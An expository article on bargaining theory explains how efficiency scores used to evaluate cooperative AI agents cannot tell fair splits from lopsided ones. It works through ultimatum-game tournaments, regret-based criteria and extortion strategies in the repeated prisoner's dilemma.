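# Surplus capture by agents that reach efficient outcomes with compliant partners

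## Surplus, Pareto efficiency and the ultimatum game

In bargaining, surplus capture occurs when one party gets most or all of the gain from an agreement. Suppose a buyer would pay up to 100 for a painting and its owner would accept as little as 60. Any price in between leaves both better off. The difference of 40 is the *surplus*, the total they gain from an agreement compared with making no deal. At a price of 80 they split it equally, and at 61 the buyer gets 39 of the 40. Economists call both sales *efficient* because each moves the painting to the person who values it more.

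Researchers who study bargaining and cooperation, among people and more recently among AI systems, often judge outcomes by their efficiency, meaning whether the parties left any possible gain unused. Efficiency does not depend on who received the gain, so an agent that keeps nearly all of it when dealing with a compliant partner can score as well as one that shares it evenly. Explaining how requires a few ideas from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide.

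### Dividing 100 units

Ana and Omar can divide 100 units of money between them if they agree on how. Their *disagreement point*, which is what each gets if they don't agree, is (0, 0), with Ana's amount first. In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), John Nash, who founded the modern theory of such situations, considered two people who can "collaborate for mutual benefit in more than one way" and set the value of no cooperation at zero for both. The disagreement point determines the size of the surplus, which is what the two can gain by agreeing. If Ana had another offer worth 30, she and Omar would have a surplus of only 70.

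A *Pareto improvement*, named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, is a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. Moving from no deal to (60, 30) is a Pareto improvement. That deal leaves 10 of the 100 units undivided, so moving from it to (65, 35) is another. No further improvement is possible, because all 100 units are now divided and Ana can gain more only if Omar gets less, and vice versa. An outcome from which no Pareto improvement is possible is *Pareto efficient*, and the set of all such outcomes is the *Pareto frontier*. For Ana and Omar, the frontier consists of every division that adds up to 100.

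So (99, 1), (50, 50) and (1, 99) are all efficient. Ana loses 49 units in a move from (99, 1) to (50, 50), and Omar loses 49 in the reverse move, so neither move is a Pareto improvement and the criterion does not rank the two divisions. If every deal must divide the full 100, the only inefficient outcome is failure to agree.

Most bargains involve more than a fixed sum. In Nash's own example, Bill and Jack barter possessions that they value differently. Jack's pen, for example, is worth 10 to Bill and 1 to Jack. Nash's theory selects the swap in which Bill gives up his book, whip, ball and bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife. By Nash's values, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. If Bill drives a harder bargain and gives up only the book and whip for the same three items, he gains 16 and Jack gains 2. Both swaps are on the Pareto frontier. If we read the values as money, the second swap has the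 larger total gain, 18 against 17, because Bill keeps the ball, which is worth 2 to him and only 1 to Jack.

The last basic idea is the *Nash equilibrium*, a combination of choices in which no party can do better by changing only its own choice. Suppose Ana and Omar each write down a claim, and each receives what they claimed if the claims add up to 100 or less, and nothing otherwise. If Ana writes 99 and Omar writes 1, neither can do better by changing only their own claim, because a higher claim would leave both with nothing and a lower one would get them less. The same reasoning makes every other pair of claims that adds up to 100 an equilibrium, including 50 and 50. If both write 100, both get nothing, but this is also an equilibrium because neither can gain by changing only their own claim. A Nash equilibrium is therefore not always efficient, and the concept does not determine how the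 money is divided.

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) calls games of this kind bargaining problems. They have several efficient equilibria, and the players share an interest in reaching one of them but have opposed preferences over which one.

### The ultimatum game and the dictator game

The simplest bargaining procedure that experimenters use is the *ultimatum game*. One player, the proposer, suggests how to divide a sum, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the proposal. If the responder accepts, both receive what the proposer suggested; if not, both get nothing and the game ends. In their survey *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments*, Güth and Kocher (2013) point out that the game is special because the sum is constant, so only a rejection can cause inefficiency.

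Nash equilibrium gives almost no guidance on what the players will do. Suppose the responder accepts 40 or more out of 100 and rejects anything less. The smallest share a responder will accept is the responder's *acceptance threshold*. A proposer who knows the threshold does best by offering exactly 40, since a lower offer earns nothing and a higher one gives away money for no return. The responder then does best by accepting 40. Neither can gain by changing alone, so this is an equilibrium. The same argument works for a threshold of 5 or 90, and as Güth and Kocher note, every possible division can be an equilibrium outcome.

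Textbooks reach a precise prediction by also requiring that the responder's rule make sense for every possible offer, not only the one actually made. Suppose a responder with a threshold of 40 unexpectedly receives an offer of 20. Rejecting it means getting 0 instead of 20, so a responder who cares only about their own money will accept, whatever they announced beforehand. A threshold of 40 never earns more than a threshold of 1 against any given offer and sometimes earns less, so game theorists call it *weakly dominated*. Once such rules are excluded, the responder accepts any positive amount. A proposer who foresees this offers the smallest positive amount, so in whole units the proposer gets 99 and the responder gets 1. An offer of zero is a borderline case because the responder gets nothing either way.

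Rejecting an offer leaves both players worse off than accepting it. If the proposer suggests (80, 20) and the responder refuses, both get nothing, so moving from (0, 0) to (80, 20) would be a Pareto improvement. People nonetheless often reject low offers. Güth and Kocher explain why this unsettled economists more than other departures from self-interest. Someone who gives up money to cooperate in a social dilemma may want the group to end up with more. A responder who turns down 20 reduces both their own income and the total, so neither greed nor a taste for efficiency can explain the choice.

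In the *dictator game*, one player divides the sum and the other cannot refuse. The textbook prediction is that the dictator keeps all 100. Every division of the full sum is efficient, and bargaining cannot break down because no agreement is needed. Experimenters compare this game with the ultimatum game because the rules differ only in the receiver's power to refuse. Under the textbook theory, that power is worth a single unit in 100, because the theory assumes the responder will accept any offer, however small.

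### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Players also bargain over a surplus in games where nobody makes an explicit offer. In the *prisoner's dilemma*, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. One common set of payoffs is as follows, with the row player's points first.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

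A player scores higher by defecting whatever the other player does, getting 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Mutual defection at (1, 1) is therefore the only Nash equilibrium of a single round, and it is the only one of the four outcomes that is not Pareto efficient.

When the same two players meet many times, each can base a choice on what the other did before, and it makes sense to measure results in average points per round. On a graph with one player's average on each axis, the players can reach any point in the quadrilateral with corners at (1, 1), (0, 5), (3, 3) and (5, 0) by varying how often each of the four outcomes occurs. The Pareto frontier is the outer edge of that figure, which runs in a straight line from (0, 5) down to (3, 3) and then in a steeper straight line to (5, 0).

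The bend comes from a condition that Baumann (2022), in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, includes in the definition of a social dilemma. Mutual cooperation must give a higher expected payoff than an even chance of exploiting or being exploited. Here the two payoffs are 3 and 2.5. Two players who took turns defecting would average 2.5 each, which puts them inside the figure.

Mutual defection serves as the disagreement point, because a player who always defects gets at least 1 per round. If both players are patient enough, nearly any pair of averages that gives each of them more than 1 can be an equilibrium of the long game, including very unequal ones. For example, if one player always cooperates and the other defects in six rounds out of ten, the defector averages 4.2 and the cooperator 1.2. Compared with mutual defection, the defector gains 3.2 points a round and the cooperator 0.2.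 This outcome is on the Pareto frontier, on the line between (3, 3) and (5, 0).

### Efficiency scores

An *efficiency score* measures how much of the available surplus a pair realises, or how close it comes to the Pareto frontier, regardless of who receives the gain. For the 100 units with a disagreement point of (0, 0), a natural score is the two players' total divided by 100. Deals at (99, 1) and (50, 50) both score 1, and a rejection scores 0. A pair that agrees on full divisions in 80 out of 100 games averages 0.8.

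The definition covers two measures, distance from the Pareto frontier and total surplus, which agree whenever the parties divide a fixed sum but can differ otherwise. In the arrangement just described, with averages of 4.2 and 1.2, the pair is on the frontier and gets a perfect score on the first measure. On the second it scores 0.85, because it has realised 3.4 of the 4 points of surplus that mutual cooperation would bring. Stastny and colleagues give a more extreme example, a game with two efficient equilibria that pay (15, 10) and (1, 11). They call the second equilibrium unreasonable because it has a lower total, more inequality and a worse result for the worst-off player. It is on the frontier, but its total is 12 out of a possible 25.

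A score based on totals is thus lower for a lopsided outcome only when taking more for oneself shrinks the total. It stays the same however the parties split a fixed sum, and in Nash's barter example Bill's hard bargain would score higher than the swap that Nash's theory selects.

There are still good reasons to use efficiency as a test. Baumann argues that researchers should judge AI systems that learn by interacting with each other on whether they converge to a Pareto-optimal outcome when an equilibrium allows one. The older test, convergence to any Nash equilibrium, accepts results as poor as mutual defection. A stricter test, the highest joint welfare, may be too hard to meet when the parties have different ideas of what is fair. Efficiency requires only that they leave no "easy wins" unclaimed. Baumann says this is a weak notion of cooperation and, separately, that agents should be able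 to resist exploitation.

An efficiency score alone does not measure who receives the gain. A partner is *compliant* if it accepts any offer better than its disagreement point, and an agent is a *taker* if it demands nearly all the surplus. When a taker proposes to a compliant partner in the ultimatum game, they settle at (99, 1) every time. Because they always reach a deal, they get the maximum efficiency score of 1, the same as a pair that always divides the money evenly.

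An agent's behaviour also affects the offers it gets. An *accepter*, for example, offers even splits and accepts every offer that improves on no deal. It never causes a deal to fail, and among partners who share evenly it collects 50 a game. But a self-interested proposer who learns that it will accept 1 has no reason to offer more. The accepter's income as a responder then drops from 50 to 1. This drop of 49 is a simple measure of its *exploitability*, meaning how much worse an agent does when a partner deliberately takes advantage of its behaviour. The efficiency score stays at 1 despite the drop.

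## What an efficiency score says about agents that take, accept or refuse

When an agent plays the ultimatum game with several partners, and every proposal divides the full sum, its average efficiency score is the share of its games that end in a deal. A small tournament can show which kinds of agent score well. It includes the taker, the accepter and a *refuser*, which offers even splits but rejects offers below a threshold, even though it then gets nothing.

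### A tournament with three agents

Every pair plays the ultimatum game twice with 100 units, so each agent proposes once. The taker offers 1, and the accepter and the refuser offer 50. The taker and the accepter accept any positive amount, and the refuser rejects anything below 40.

Suppose a tester pairs each agent only with an accepter. The refuser and a second accepter each split everything evenly with that partner, while the taker keeps 99 whenever it proposes. Every game ends in a deal, so all three agents score 100% on efficiency.

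If the tester instead enters one agent of each kind, they play six games.

| Proposer | Responder | Offer | Proposer gets | Responder gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taker | Accepter | 1 | 99 | 1 |
| Accepter | Taker | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Taker | Refuser | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Refuser | Taker | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Accepter | Refuser | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Refuser | Accepter | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The only game that ended without a deal was the one in which the taker offered the refuser 1. The accepter did not play in that game, so it scores 100%. The taker and the refuser each made deals in three of their four games, so both score 75%.

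The agents rank differently by earnings than by efficiency. The taker averages 49.75 a game, the accepter 37.75 and the refuser 37.5. The refuser is 25 percentage points behind the accepter on efficiency but earned one unit less over four games, because it turned down only one unit. The taker has the same efficiency score as the refuser but earns 12.25 more per game.

The scores also depend on who else is in the tournament.

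| Agents in the tournament | Taker | Accepter | Refuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of each | 75% | 100% | 75% |
| Two takers, one accepter, one refuser | 83.3% | 100% | 66.7% |
| One taker, one accepter, two refusers | 66.7% | 100% | 83.3% |
| Nine takers, one accepter, one refuser | 95% | 100% | 55% |

With two takers, the refuser comes last. It fails to reach a deal with either of them, while the takers make deals with each other because each accepts the other's offer of 1. With two refusers, the taker comes last by the same margin. The agents behave the same way in every row, but a taker or a refuser scores well when many of its partners are the same type.

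The accepter scores 100% in every row because it accepts whatever it gets and nobody turns down its offer of 50. A developer who selected agents by efficiency could not find one that scores higher. But the accepter's income falls as takers join, averaging 37.75 a game with one taker and 33.67 with two.

If the taker can learn, it finds that offering the refuser 1 earns nothing, so it tries 40, which the refuser accepts. It still offers the accepter 1. All three agents now score 100%. They would also all score 100% if the refuser accepted 1, but the refuser would then get 1 from the taker instead of 40.

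| Average earnings per game | Taker | Accepter | Refuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taker offers the refuser 1 and is rejected | 49.75 | 37.75 | 37.5 |
| Taker learns to offer the refuser 40 | 64.75 | 37.75 | 47.5 |
| Refuser gives in and accepts 1 | 74.5 | 37.75 | 37.75 |

Either change is a Pareto improvement on the first row, and both changes lead to the same efficiency score. The taker would prefer the refuser to give in, and the refuser would prefer a better offer.

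The earlier rejections also continue to lower the refuser's score. Suppose the three agents play the tournament ten times, and the taker offers the refuser 1 in the first two and 40 in the other eight. Over the ten tournaments, the refuser scores 95% and averages 45.5 a game, while the accepter scores 100% and averages 37.75. Each rejection lowers the score, but accepting 40 adds no more to it than accepting 1 would, so the refuser ranks below the accepter despite earning more.

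The accepter gained nothing here because the taker could tell its partners apart. If the taker had to make everyone the same offer, it would still do better offering 40, which earns it 60 from each partner, than offering 1, which earns it 99 from the accepter alone. The accepter would then also average 47.5, without rejecting anything.

### Criteria that use Pareto dominance

Research on learning agents uses more careful criteria than a share of deals. *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations of Socially Rational Agents* (Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok, 2024) considers an AI agent that must cooperate with strangers after seeing records of how those strangers treat each other. Its definition of successful cooperation has to work when the parties want different things, and it is based on the *Pareto-optimal Nash equilibrium*, an equilibrium of the one-round game such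 that no other equilibrium gives both players strictly more.

Two agents play the game for T rounds, with payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1. They are *compatible* if, with probability at least 1 − δ, there is some Pareto-optimal equilibrium for which

(player's payoff in that equilibrium) − (player's actual average payoff) ≤ ε

holds for both players. Here ε is the shortfall that the definition tolerates and δ is the permitted chance of failure. If the players have private preferences, the condition must hold whatever those preferences are. Çelikok, Bandyopadhyay and Loftin (2025), in *Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents*, propose the same definition for AI assistants that work with one person over a long period.

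We can test a 99/1 split in the ultimatum game, with offers from 1 to 99 and all payoffs divided by 100. A proposer who offers 1 and a responder who accepts 1 are in equilibrium. No other equilibrium gives the proposer more than 0.99, so this one is Pareto-optimal. A taker proposing to an accepter gets 0.99 and the accepter gets 0.01, so the pair is compatible even with ε set to zero. When the taker proposes to the refuser, both get 0. The nearest equilibrium is the even split, which would give each of them 0.5, so the pair is incompatible for any ε below 0.5.

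A 99/1 split meets the definition because the definition requires only *some* Pareto-optimal equilibrium. Loftin and colleagues give an example in which agents identify each other through an opening sequence of moves and then play a "convention", which can be any Pareto-optimal equilibrium they have settled on, including one that gives the proposer 99.

*Towards a Unifying Model of Rationality in Multiagent Systems* (Loftin, Çelikok and Oliehoek, 2023) requires the bound to hold for "either" player, while the two later papers require it for "both". If "either" means at least one, a rejected offer also passes when ε is 0.01, because a 99/1 split gives the responder only 0.01 more than no deal.

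The benchmark can also be lower than the Pareto frontier. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium is mutual defection, worth 1 point to each player, so two agents that defect forever are compatible. The two players in the previous section who averaged 4.2 and 1.2 are also compatible, since both got more than 1. Loftin and colleagues use equilibria as the standard because they also want agents to be individually rational, which rules out cooperation in this game.

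They call that second requirement *consistency*. It limits an agent's *external regret*, which is how much more the agent would have earned by always using its best single action if its partner's actions had stayed the same. A group is *socially intelligent* if its members are all consistent and any two of them are compatible.

The refuser is not consistent, because consistency has to hold against every possible partner, and against a proposer who always offers 39 it loses 0.39 a round compared with accepting. The accepter is not consistent either, because it offers 50 to responders who would take 1 and so loses 0.49 a round. But an agent that accepts everything and proposes using a standard low-regret learning rule is consistent if the game is long enough. When two such agents meet, the proposer's offers drift down towards 1, which makes the agents compatible, so the pair counts as socially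 intelligent. External regret holds the partner's actions fixed, so if a refusal leads to a better offer later, that offer does not reduce the regret from the refusal.

Loftin and colleagues evaluate the AI agent by *altruistic regret*, which they call "the most natural measure of successful cooperation" in their setting. It is based on the partner's payoff, not the agent's own. The benchmark is the payoff the partner would get in the Pareto-optimal equilibrium that is worst for the partner. Altruistic regret is this benchmark minus the partner's actual payoff in each round, summed over all rounds.

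In the ultimatum game, the benchmark for altruistic regret is 0.01, the responder's payoff in the efficient equilibrium that is worst for it. A 99/1 split gives the responder that amount, so the taker has zero regret and passes. A rejected offer adds only 0.01 of regret per round, while an efficiency score counts the whole lost deal. If the rules also allow offers of 0, the benchmark drops to 0, and an agent whose offers are always rejected has no regret. The same problem arises in games that don't involve dividing money. In Stastny and colleagues' game, the benchmark for a partner in the row player's position would be 1, although the other efficient equilibrium pays that player 15.

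Altruistic regret can distinguish a fair offer from a poor one if it is allowed to go below zero. Offering 50 gives −0.49 a round, which is better than the taker's zero. But offering 99 gives −0.98, so an agent that minimized the measure would give nearly everything away. The authors expect that outcomes with low regret for the partner will usually have low regret for the AI agent too. That is reasonable for shared tasks, but when two parties divide a fixed sum, one side's gain is the other's loss.

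Loftin and colleagues' main theoretical result is an upper limit on altruistic regret, so it guarantees the partner only roughly its benchmark payoff. The agent that achieves this limit first imitates members of the population until average play is close to some efficient equilibrium. It then commits to a fixed strategy, chosen so that the partner's best response gives the partner at least the same payoff as before. They call this strategy "coercive", although its purpose is to protect the partner. A self-interested partner either continues as before or switches to something better for itself. The partner therefore keeps about half if the population's convention was an even split, but a responder is sure of only about 1 if the convention was 99/1.

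Other criteria use a total or an average. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) studies people who each hand their decisions to an AI agent, and rates how well the agents work together from 0 to 1. For agents that respond optimally to each other, 0 is the average payoff in the game's worst equilibrium and 1 is the highest average the game allows. In the previous section's game, where Ana and Omar each write down a claim, both write 100 and get nothing in the worst equilibrium. Every full division averages 50 per person, so (99, 1) gets the maximum rating of 1, the same as (50, 50). Sourbut, Hammond and Wood say that their concepts do not depend heavily on using the average, and a different welfare function could rate the two divisions differently.

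### What "joint welfare" leaves open

Much of this work belongs to *cooperative AI*, a field that studies how AI can help people and machines cooperate. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) sets out the field's research agenda. It defines the scope as AI research that helps individuals "find ways to improve their joint welfare", and describes this problem as "relatively well defined and unambiguous" for any given situation and set of agents.

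That is true when the alternative is no deal. Both (99, 1) and (50, 50) leave Ana and Omar better off than (0, 0), so either improves their joint welfare on any reasonable definition. Which of the two is better depends on the definition. They are equal if joint welfare means the total, and the even split is better if gains to the worse-off person count for more.

In a footnote, the paper suggests thinking of cooperation as "a Pareto-superior action profile" in a situation where the players could have done worse. It also mentions Kaldor-Hicks efficiency, a weaker test that counts a change as an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers, whether or not they do. Bill's hard bargain in Nash's barter example passes this test. Compared with the swap that Nash's theory selects, Bill gains 4 and Jack loses 3, so Bill could repay Jack and still come out ahead. The hard bargain is not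 a Pareto improvement over that swap, because Bill doesn't repay Jack.

Dafoe and colleagues present fairness as something people may need in order to reach an agreement. In their example of pandemic preparedness, governments may have to agree on "a fair (enough) division of investment" when the expected harm and the ability to pay are uneven. On this view, an unfair proposal is a problem because someone may reject it, so the problem disappears when a partner accepts any proposal.

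Definitions of the skill itself are just as open. Dafoe and colleagues define *social intelligence*, in a different sense from Loftin's, as "the ability of groups to effectively cooperate to solve the problems they face". A group of one taker and many accepters would do well by that definition, because it always divides the money. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research in the field, defines *cooperative intelligence* as "the skills required for promoting cooperation between humans, machines, or organisations". It says defining those skills fully will take more research.

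The foundation wants to support capabilities that raise social welfare in many environments, and favours them over skills that also help an agent deceive or disempower others. The taker in the tournament shows how hard it can be to separate the two. By learning that the refuser would accept 40, it turned a failed game into a deal worth 100 units, but the same skill let it find the least it could offer. Dafoe and colleagues warn that cooperative competence can be hard to separate from coercion and competition.

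The Cooperative AI Foundation's course *Cooperative Agents* calls a formal definition of a cooperative agent "tricky". It points out that most people and companies would choose an assistant that negotiates good deals for them over one that always puts the common good first. An accepter would therefore be hard to sell to them, however high its efficiency score.

### The defence of efficiency as a neutral test

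The best argument for judging outcomes by the Pareto criterion is that it requires few assumptions. To say that (60, 30) is better than (0, 0), we only need to know that Ana and Omar both prefer it. We do not need to know whether a unit of money matters more to one than to the other.

Comparisons that add people's utilities together need those utilities to be on a common scale. A utility is a number that represents how much someone prefers an outcome, and Sourbut and colleagues rely on the standard result that multiplying all of a person's utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, leaves the person's preferences unchanged. Suppose Ana and Omar's utilities are (99, 1) under one division and (50, 50) under another, so both add up to 100. If we multiply Omar's utilities by 10, the totals become 109 and 550, although neither person's preferences have changed. The Pareto comparison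 also stays the same, since Ana still prefers the first division and Omar the second.

Choosing a single point on the frontier therefore means deciding how much weight each person gets. Sourbut and colleagues show that this matters even when the AI agents are perfectly capable and each has exactly the same preferences as its user. The outcome is then sure to be on the users' Pareto frontier, but it may not have the highest total utility for the users, because the agents' utilities may implicitly weight people differently. Sourbut and colleagues describe these weights as capturing a notion of fairness. A developer whose users disagree about fairness has good reason not to choose the weights for them, which is close to Baumann's reason for preferring efficiency to a stricter test.

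The Pareto criterion is also compatible with most views about fairness. If someone thinks an outcome is better when some people gain and nobody loses, their best outcome is on the Pareto frontier. This is true both for people who want the highest total and for people who care most about the worst-off person but still welcome gains to others.

This is a strong defence of the Pareto criterion, but it does not fully apply to efficiency scores. A score based on total surplus adds the parties' gains together. If the gains represent welfare, adding them requires the comparison between people that the Pareto criterion avoids. If they are amounts of money, the total measures money, not welfare. A score based on distance to the frontier has a similar problem, because the distance depends on the units of each person's utility. Only a yes-or-no test of whether an outcome is on the frontier avoids this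 problem.

An efficiency score also differs from the Pareto criterion in that it ranks all outcomes, while the Pareto criterion leaves many pairs unranked. In the run of ten tournaments, the refuser turned down two offers of 1 and then received eight offers of 40. The taker, the accepter and the refuser averaged 61.75, 37.75 and 45.5. Had the refuser accepted 1 every time, they would have averaged 74.5, 37.75 and 37.75. Accepting would have raised the taker's average and lowered the refuser's, so neither outcome is a Pareto improvement on the other. Yet the refuser's efficiency score was 95% and would have been 100% had it accepted every offer.

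Within a single game, the Pareto criterion counts against the refuser, because accepting 1 would have left both players better off than rejecting it, but over the whole run it does not, because the rejections changed the later offers. Scoring each game separately and averaging the results assumes that the games do not affect each other.

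## Strategies that take most of the surplus in repeated games

In a repeated game, an agent can take most of the surplus from a partner that simply tries to earn as much as it can. The agent only needs to settle on a way of playing and let the partner adjust. It doesn't need to make an explicit offer or move first.

### Bully

The simplest such strategy is Bully, which *Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games* (Littman and Stone, 2001) presents for play against learning algorithms. Bully calculates the payoff it would get from each of its actions if the partner gave its best reply, then plays the action with the highest payoff in every round.

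Their clearest example is the game of Chicken, named after two drivers who speed towards each other until one swerves. Cooperating means swerving.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 1.5, 3.5 |
| **Defect** | 3.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

Bully always defects. The partner then does best by cooperating, which gives the partner 1.5 instead of 1 and gives Bully 3.5. If Bully cooperated, the partner would do best by defecting, and Bully would get only 1.5.

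The partner gets 1.5, which it could have guaranteed itself by always cooperating. Bully gets all the gain above that level. The outcome is still Pareto efficient, because 3.5 is the highest payoff in the table and Bully gets it only when the partner gets 1.5.

Littman and Stone tested Bully against Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the long-run payoff of each action from experience and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. Their learners chose at random one time in ten to keep exploring. Over the last 5,000 of 30,000 rounds, Bully averaged about 3.37. It would have averaged 3.5 if the learner had always cooperated, but the random choices made the learner defect in about one round in twenty, and 0.95 × 3.5 + 0.05 × 1 = 3.375. When two of the simplest learners played each other, they averaged 2.45, because chance decided which of them yielded.

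Littman and Stone comment that in Chicken "there is an incentive to act stupid". A player that never responds to its partner's behaviour does better than a player that responds, provided the partner is responsive. If both players use Bully, they get 1 each, the worst joint result in the table.

Bully fails in the prisoner's dilemma because the best reply to either action is to defect. Bully therefore defects too, and it averaged only 1.2 against the learners. Littman and Stone's other strategy, Godfather, cooperates conditionally. In the prisoner's dilemma it is the same as *tit for tat*, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move. Godfather averaged 2.95 against a learner that could remember its own previous action, because that learner could discover that cooperating now leads to cooperation in the next round. Godfather's condition splits the surplus evenly, but other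 conditions can give a player much more than half.

### Fixing the ratio of gains

William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that one player in a repeated prisoner's dilemma can make its gain over mutual defection a fixed multiple of the partner's gain, whatever the partner does (*Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, 2012). They call this multiple the extortion factor, χ (chi). A rule that enforces a factor above 1 is an *extortion strategy*.

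Suppose Ana uses such a rule against Omar, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. She cooperates with a probability that depends only on what happened in the last round. The four probabilities are p(CC), p(CD), p(DC) and p(DD), where the first letter is Ana's last move and the second is Omar's.

Press and Dyson derived the result with determinants, which is why they named the wider family *zero-determinant strategies*. There is a shorter proof in Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*. It follows how Ana's probability of cooperating changes from one round to the next. If she cooperated in the last round, the probability moves from 1 to p, a change of p − 1. If she defected, it moves from 0 to p, a change of p. Over many rounds, the expected changes add up to the difference between her final and initial probabilities of cooperating.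 That difference is never more than 1 in size, so the average change per round shrinks to zero as the game goes on. If f(CC) is the long-run share of rounds in which both cooperate, and so on for the other outcomes, then

f(CC) × [p(CC) − 1] + f(CD) × [p(CD) − 1] + f(DC) × p(DC) + f(DD) × p(DD) = 0

Omar's behaviour affects the shares, but the equation holds whatever he does. Ana controls the four numbers that multiply the shares. She sets each of them equal to

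φ × [(Ana's payoff − 1) − χ × (Omar's payoff − 1)]

using the payoffs from that outcome, where φ is a small positive number that she also chooses. The left side of the first equation then becomes φ times the long-run average of the expression in brackets. Since that average must be zero,

Ana's average − 1 = χ × (Omar's average − 1)

For χ = 3, Press and Dyson's example uses φ = 1/26.

| Last round (Ana, Omar) | Ana's gain over 1 | Omar's gain over 1 | Ana's gain − 3 × Omar's | Multiplied by 1/26 | Ana's probability of cooperating next |
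|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 2 | 2 | −4 | −2/13 | 11/13 |
| CD | −1 | 4 | −13 | −1/2 | 1/2 |
| DC | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7/26 | 7/26 |
| DD | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first two rows, the last column is 1 plus the number before it, because Ana had just cooperated. φ can be at most 1/13 here, because a larger value would make the probability in the second row negative. Setting χ = 1 and φ = 1/5 in the same formula gives the probabilities 1, 0, 1 and 0, which is tit for tat, the rule best known for fairness.

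Omar can't escape by remembering more than Ana does or by changing his strategy from round to round. Press and Dyson prove both points separately, but they also follow from the argument above, which holds however Omar chooses his moves.

### Extorting a compliant partner

If Omar always cooperates, each round ends in either mutual cooperation or Ana defecting against him. She switches from the first to the second with probability 2/13 and back with probability 7/26. In the long run the switches in each direction must balance, so f(CC) × 2/13 = f(DC) × 7/26. Both therefore cooperate in 7 of every 11 rounds, and Ana defects in the other 4.

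Ana averages (7 × 3 + 4 × 5)/11 = 41/11, or about 3.73 points a round. Omar averages (7 × 3 + 4 × 0)/11 = 21/11, or about 1.91. Ana's gain over mutual defection is 30/11 and Omar's is 10/11, so she gains three times as much as he does.

This outcome is Pareto efficient. In a single round, three times Ana's payoff plus twice Omar's is 15 for (3, 3), 15 for (5, 0), 10 for (0, 5) and 5 for (1, 1), so the same weighted sum of their averages cannot exceed 15. Their averages reach this maximum, since 3 × 41/11 + 2 × 21/11 = 15. Neither can gain without the other losing, because that would raise the sum above 15. The same proof works for every extortion factor, because when a partner always cooperates, only (3, 3) and (5, 0) can occur, and both give 15.

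It also shows that Omar has no better reply than always cooperating. Let g be his gain over mutual defection. Ana's rule makes her gain χg, so the weighted sum is 3(1 + χg) + 2(1 + g), which can't be more than 15. Omar's gain is therefore at most 10/(2 + 3χ), which he gets by always cooperating.

| Extortion factor χ | Ana's average | Omar's average | Ana's share of the gains | Share of available surplus realised |
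|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 50% | 100% |
| 3 | 3.73 | 1.91 | 75% | 91% |
| 10 | 4.13 | 1.31 | 91% | 86% |
| 99 | 4.31 | 1.03 | 99% | 84% |

With χ = 99, Ana and Omar split their gains in the same proportions as a taker and an accepter in the ultimatum game. Every row is on the Pareto frontier, but a score based on total surplus falls as Ana takes more, because a round in which she defects and Omar cooperates produces 5 points, while mutual cooperation produces 6. At χ = 3 the total is 62/11, which is 94% of the maximum of 6, or 91% counting only the surplus over mutual defection.

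The loss is limited, since the surplus score stays above 83% however large χ becomes. Two players who both cooperate in 84% of rounds and both defect in the rest would also score 84%, but each would average 2.68 per round.

### Why a learner gives in

Omar can gain by cooperating even if he starts out defecting. Suppose he has been defecting, so both players get 1 point a round, and he cooperates once before going back to defection. He gets 0 in that round, so he loses 1 point. Ana cooperates in the next round with probability 7/26. She then continues with probability 1/2 after each round in which he defects, so once she starts, she cooperates for two rounds on average. Omar gets 5 instead of 1 in each of those rounds. His expected net gain is −1 + 4 × 2 × 7/26 = 15/13, or about 1.15 points. Ana's is 45/13, three times as much.

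An algorithm that adjusts its behaviour to raise its own payoff will therefore cooperate more. Press and Dyson simulated such a learner against an extortion factor of 5, with ten different assumptions about how easily it could change each part of its strategy. In every case it reached the maximum payoffs, about 3.94 for the extortioner and 1.59 for itself. Press and Dyson suspected that this would always happen but had not proved it.

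*The Robustness of Zero-Determinant Strategies in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Chen and Zinger, 2014) proves that a learner whose payoff keeps rising until no small change would improve it always ends up with the highest payoff available against the extortioner. The theorem requires the sum of the payoffs to a lone defector and a lone cooperator to lie between twice the mutual-defection payoff and twice the mutual-cooperation payoff. With the usual numbers, the sum is 5 and the limits are 2 and 6. *Adapting paths against zero-determinant strategies in repeated prisoner's dilemma games* (2021) extends the analysis to players who give less weight to later rounds.

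The condition on payoffs matters because without it learners can get stuck at mutual defection. Mirani and McAvoy (2021), in *Payoff landscapes and the robustness of selfish optimization in iterated games*, raised the mutual-defection payoff to 3 and the mutual-cooperation payoff to 4, and kept 5 and 0 for the other outcomes. A first attempt at cooperation then lost the learner 3 points instead of 1. They ran learners from 100 random starting points against each of 100 strategies, with χ ranging from 1 to 20. Against every strategy, some learners got stuck at mutual defection, about 15% on average, though most learners still reached the maximum.

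Strategies that don't enforce a fixed ratio can fail against learners. With the usual payoffs, a learner facing one such strategy could have earned 2.57 a round while the other player earned 3.29, but about 61% of learners ended up defecting repeatedly, and both players got about 1. Extortion works reliably because it fixes the ratio of the players' gains, so anything that helps the learner also helps the extortioner.

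Greedier strategies, those with a larger χ, weaken this incentive. By Press and Dyson's formula, the benefit to Omar of a first cooperative move is 15/(1 + 4χ), which falls from 1.15 points at χ = 3 to 0.04 at χ = 99. As χ grows without limit, Ana's average approaches 13/3, Omar's approaches 1, and his incentive to cooperate disappears.

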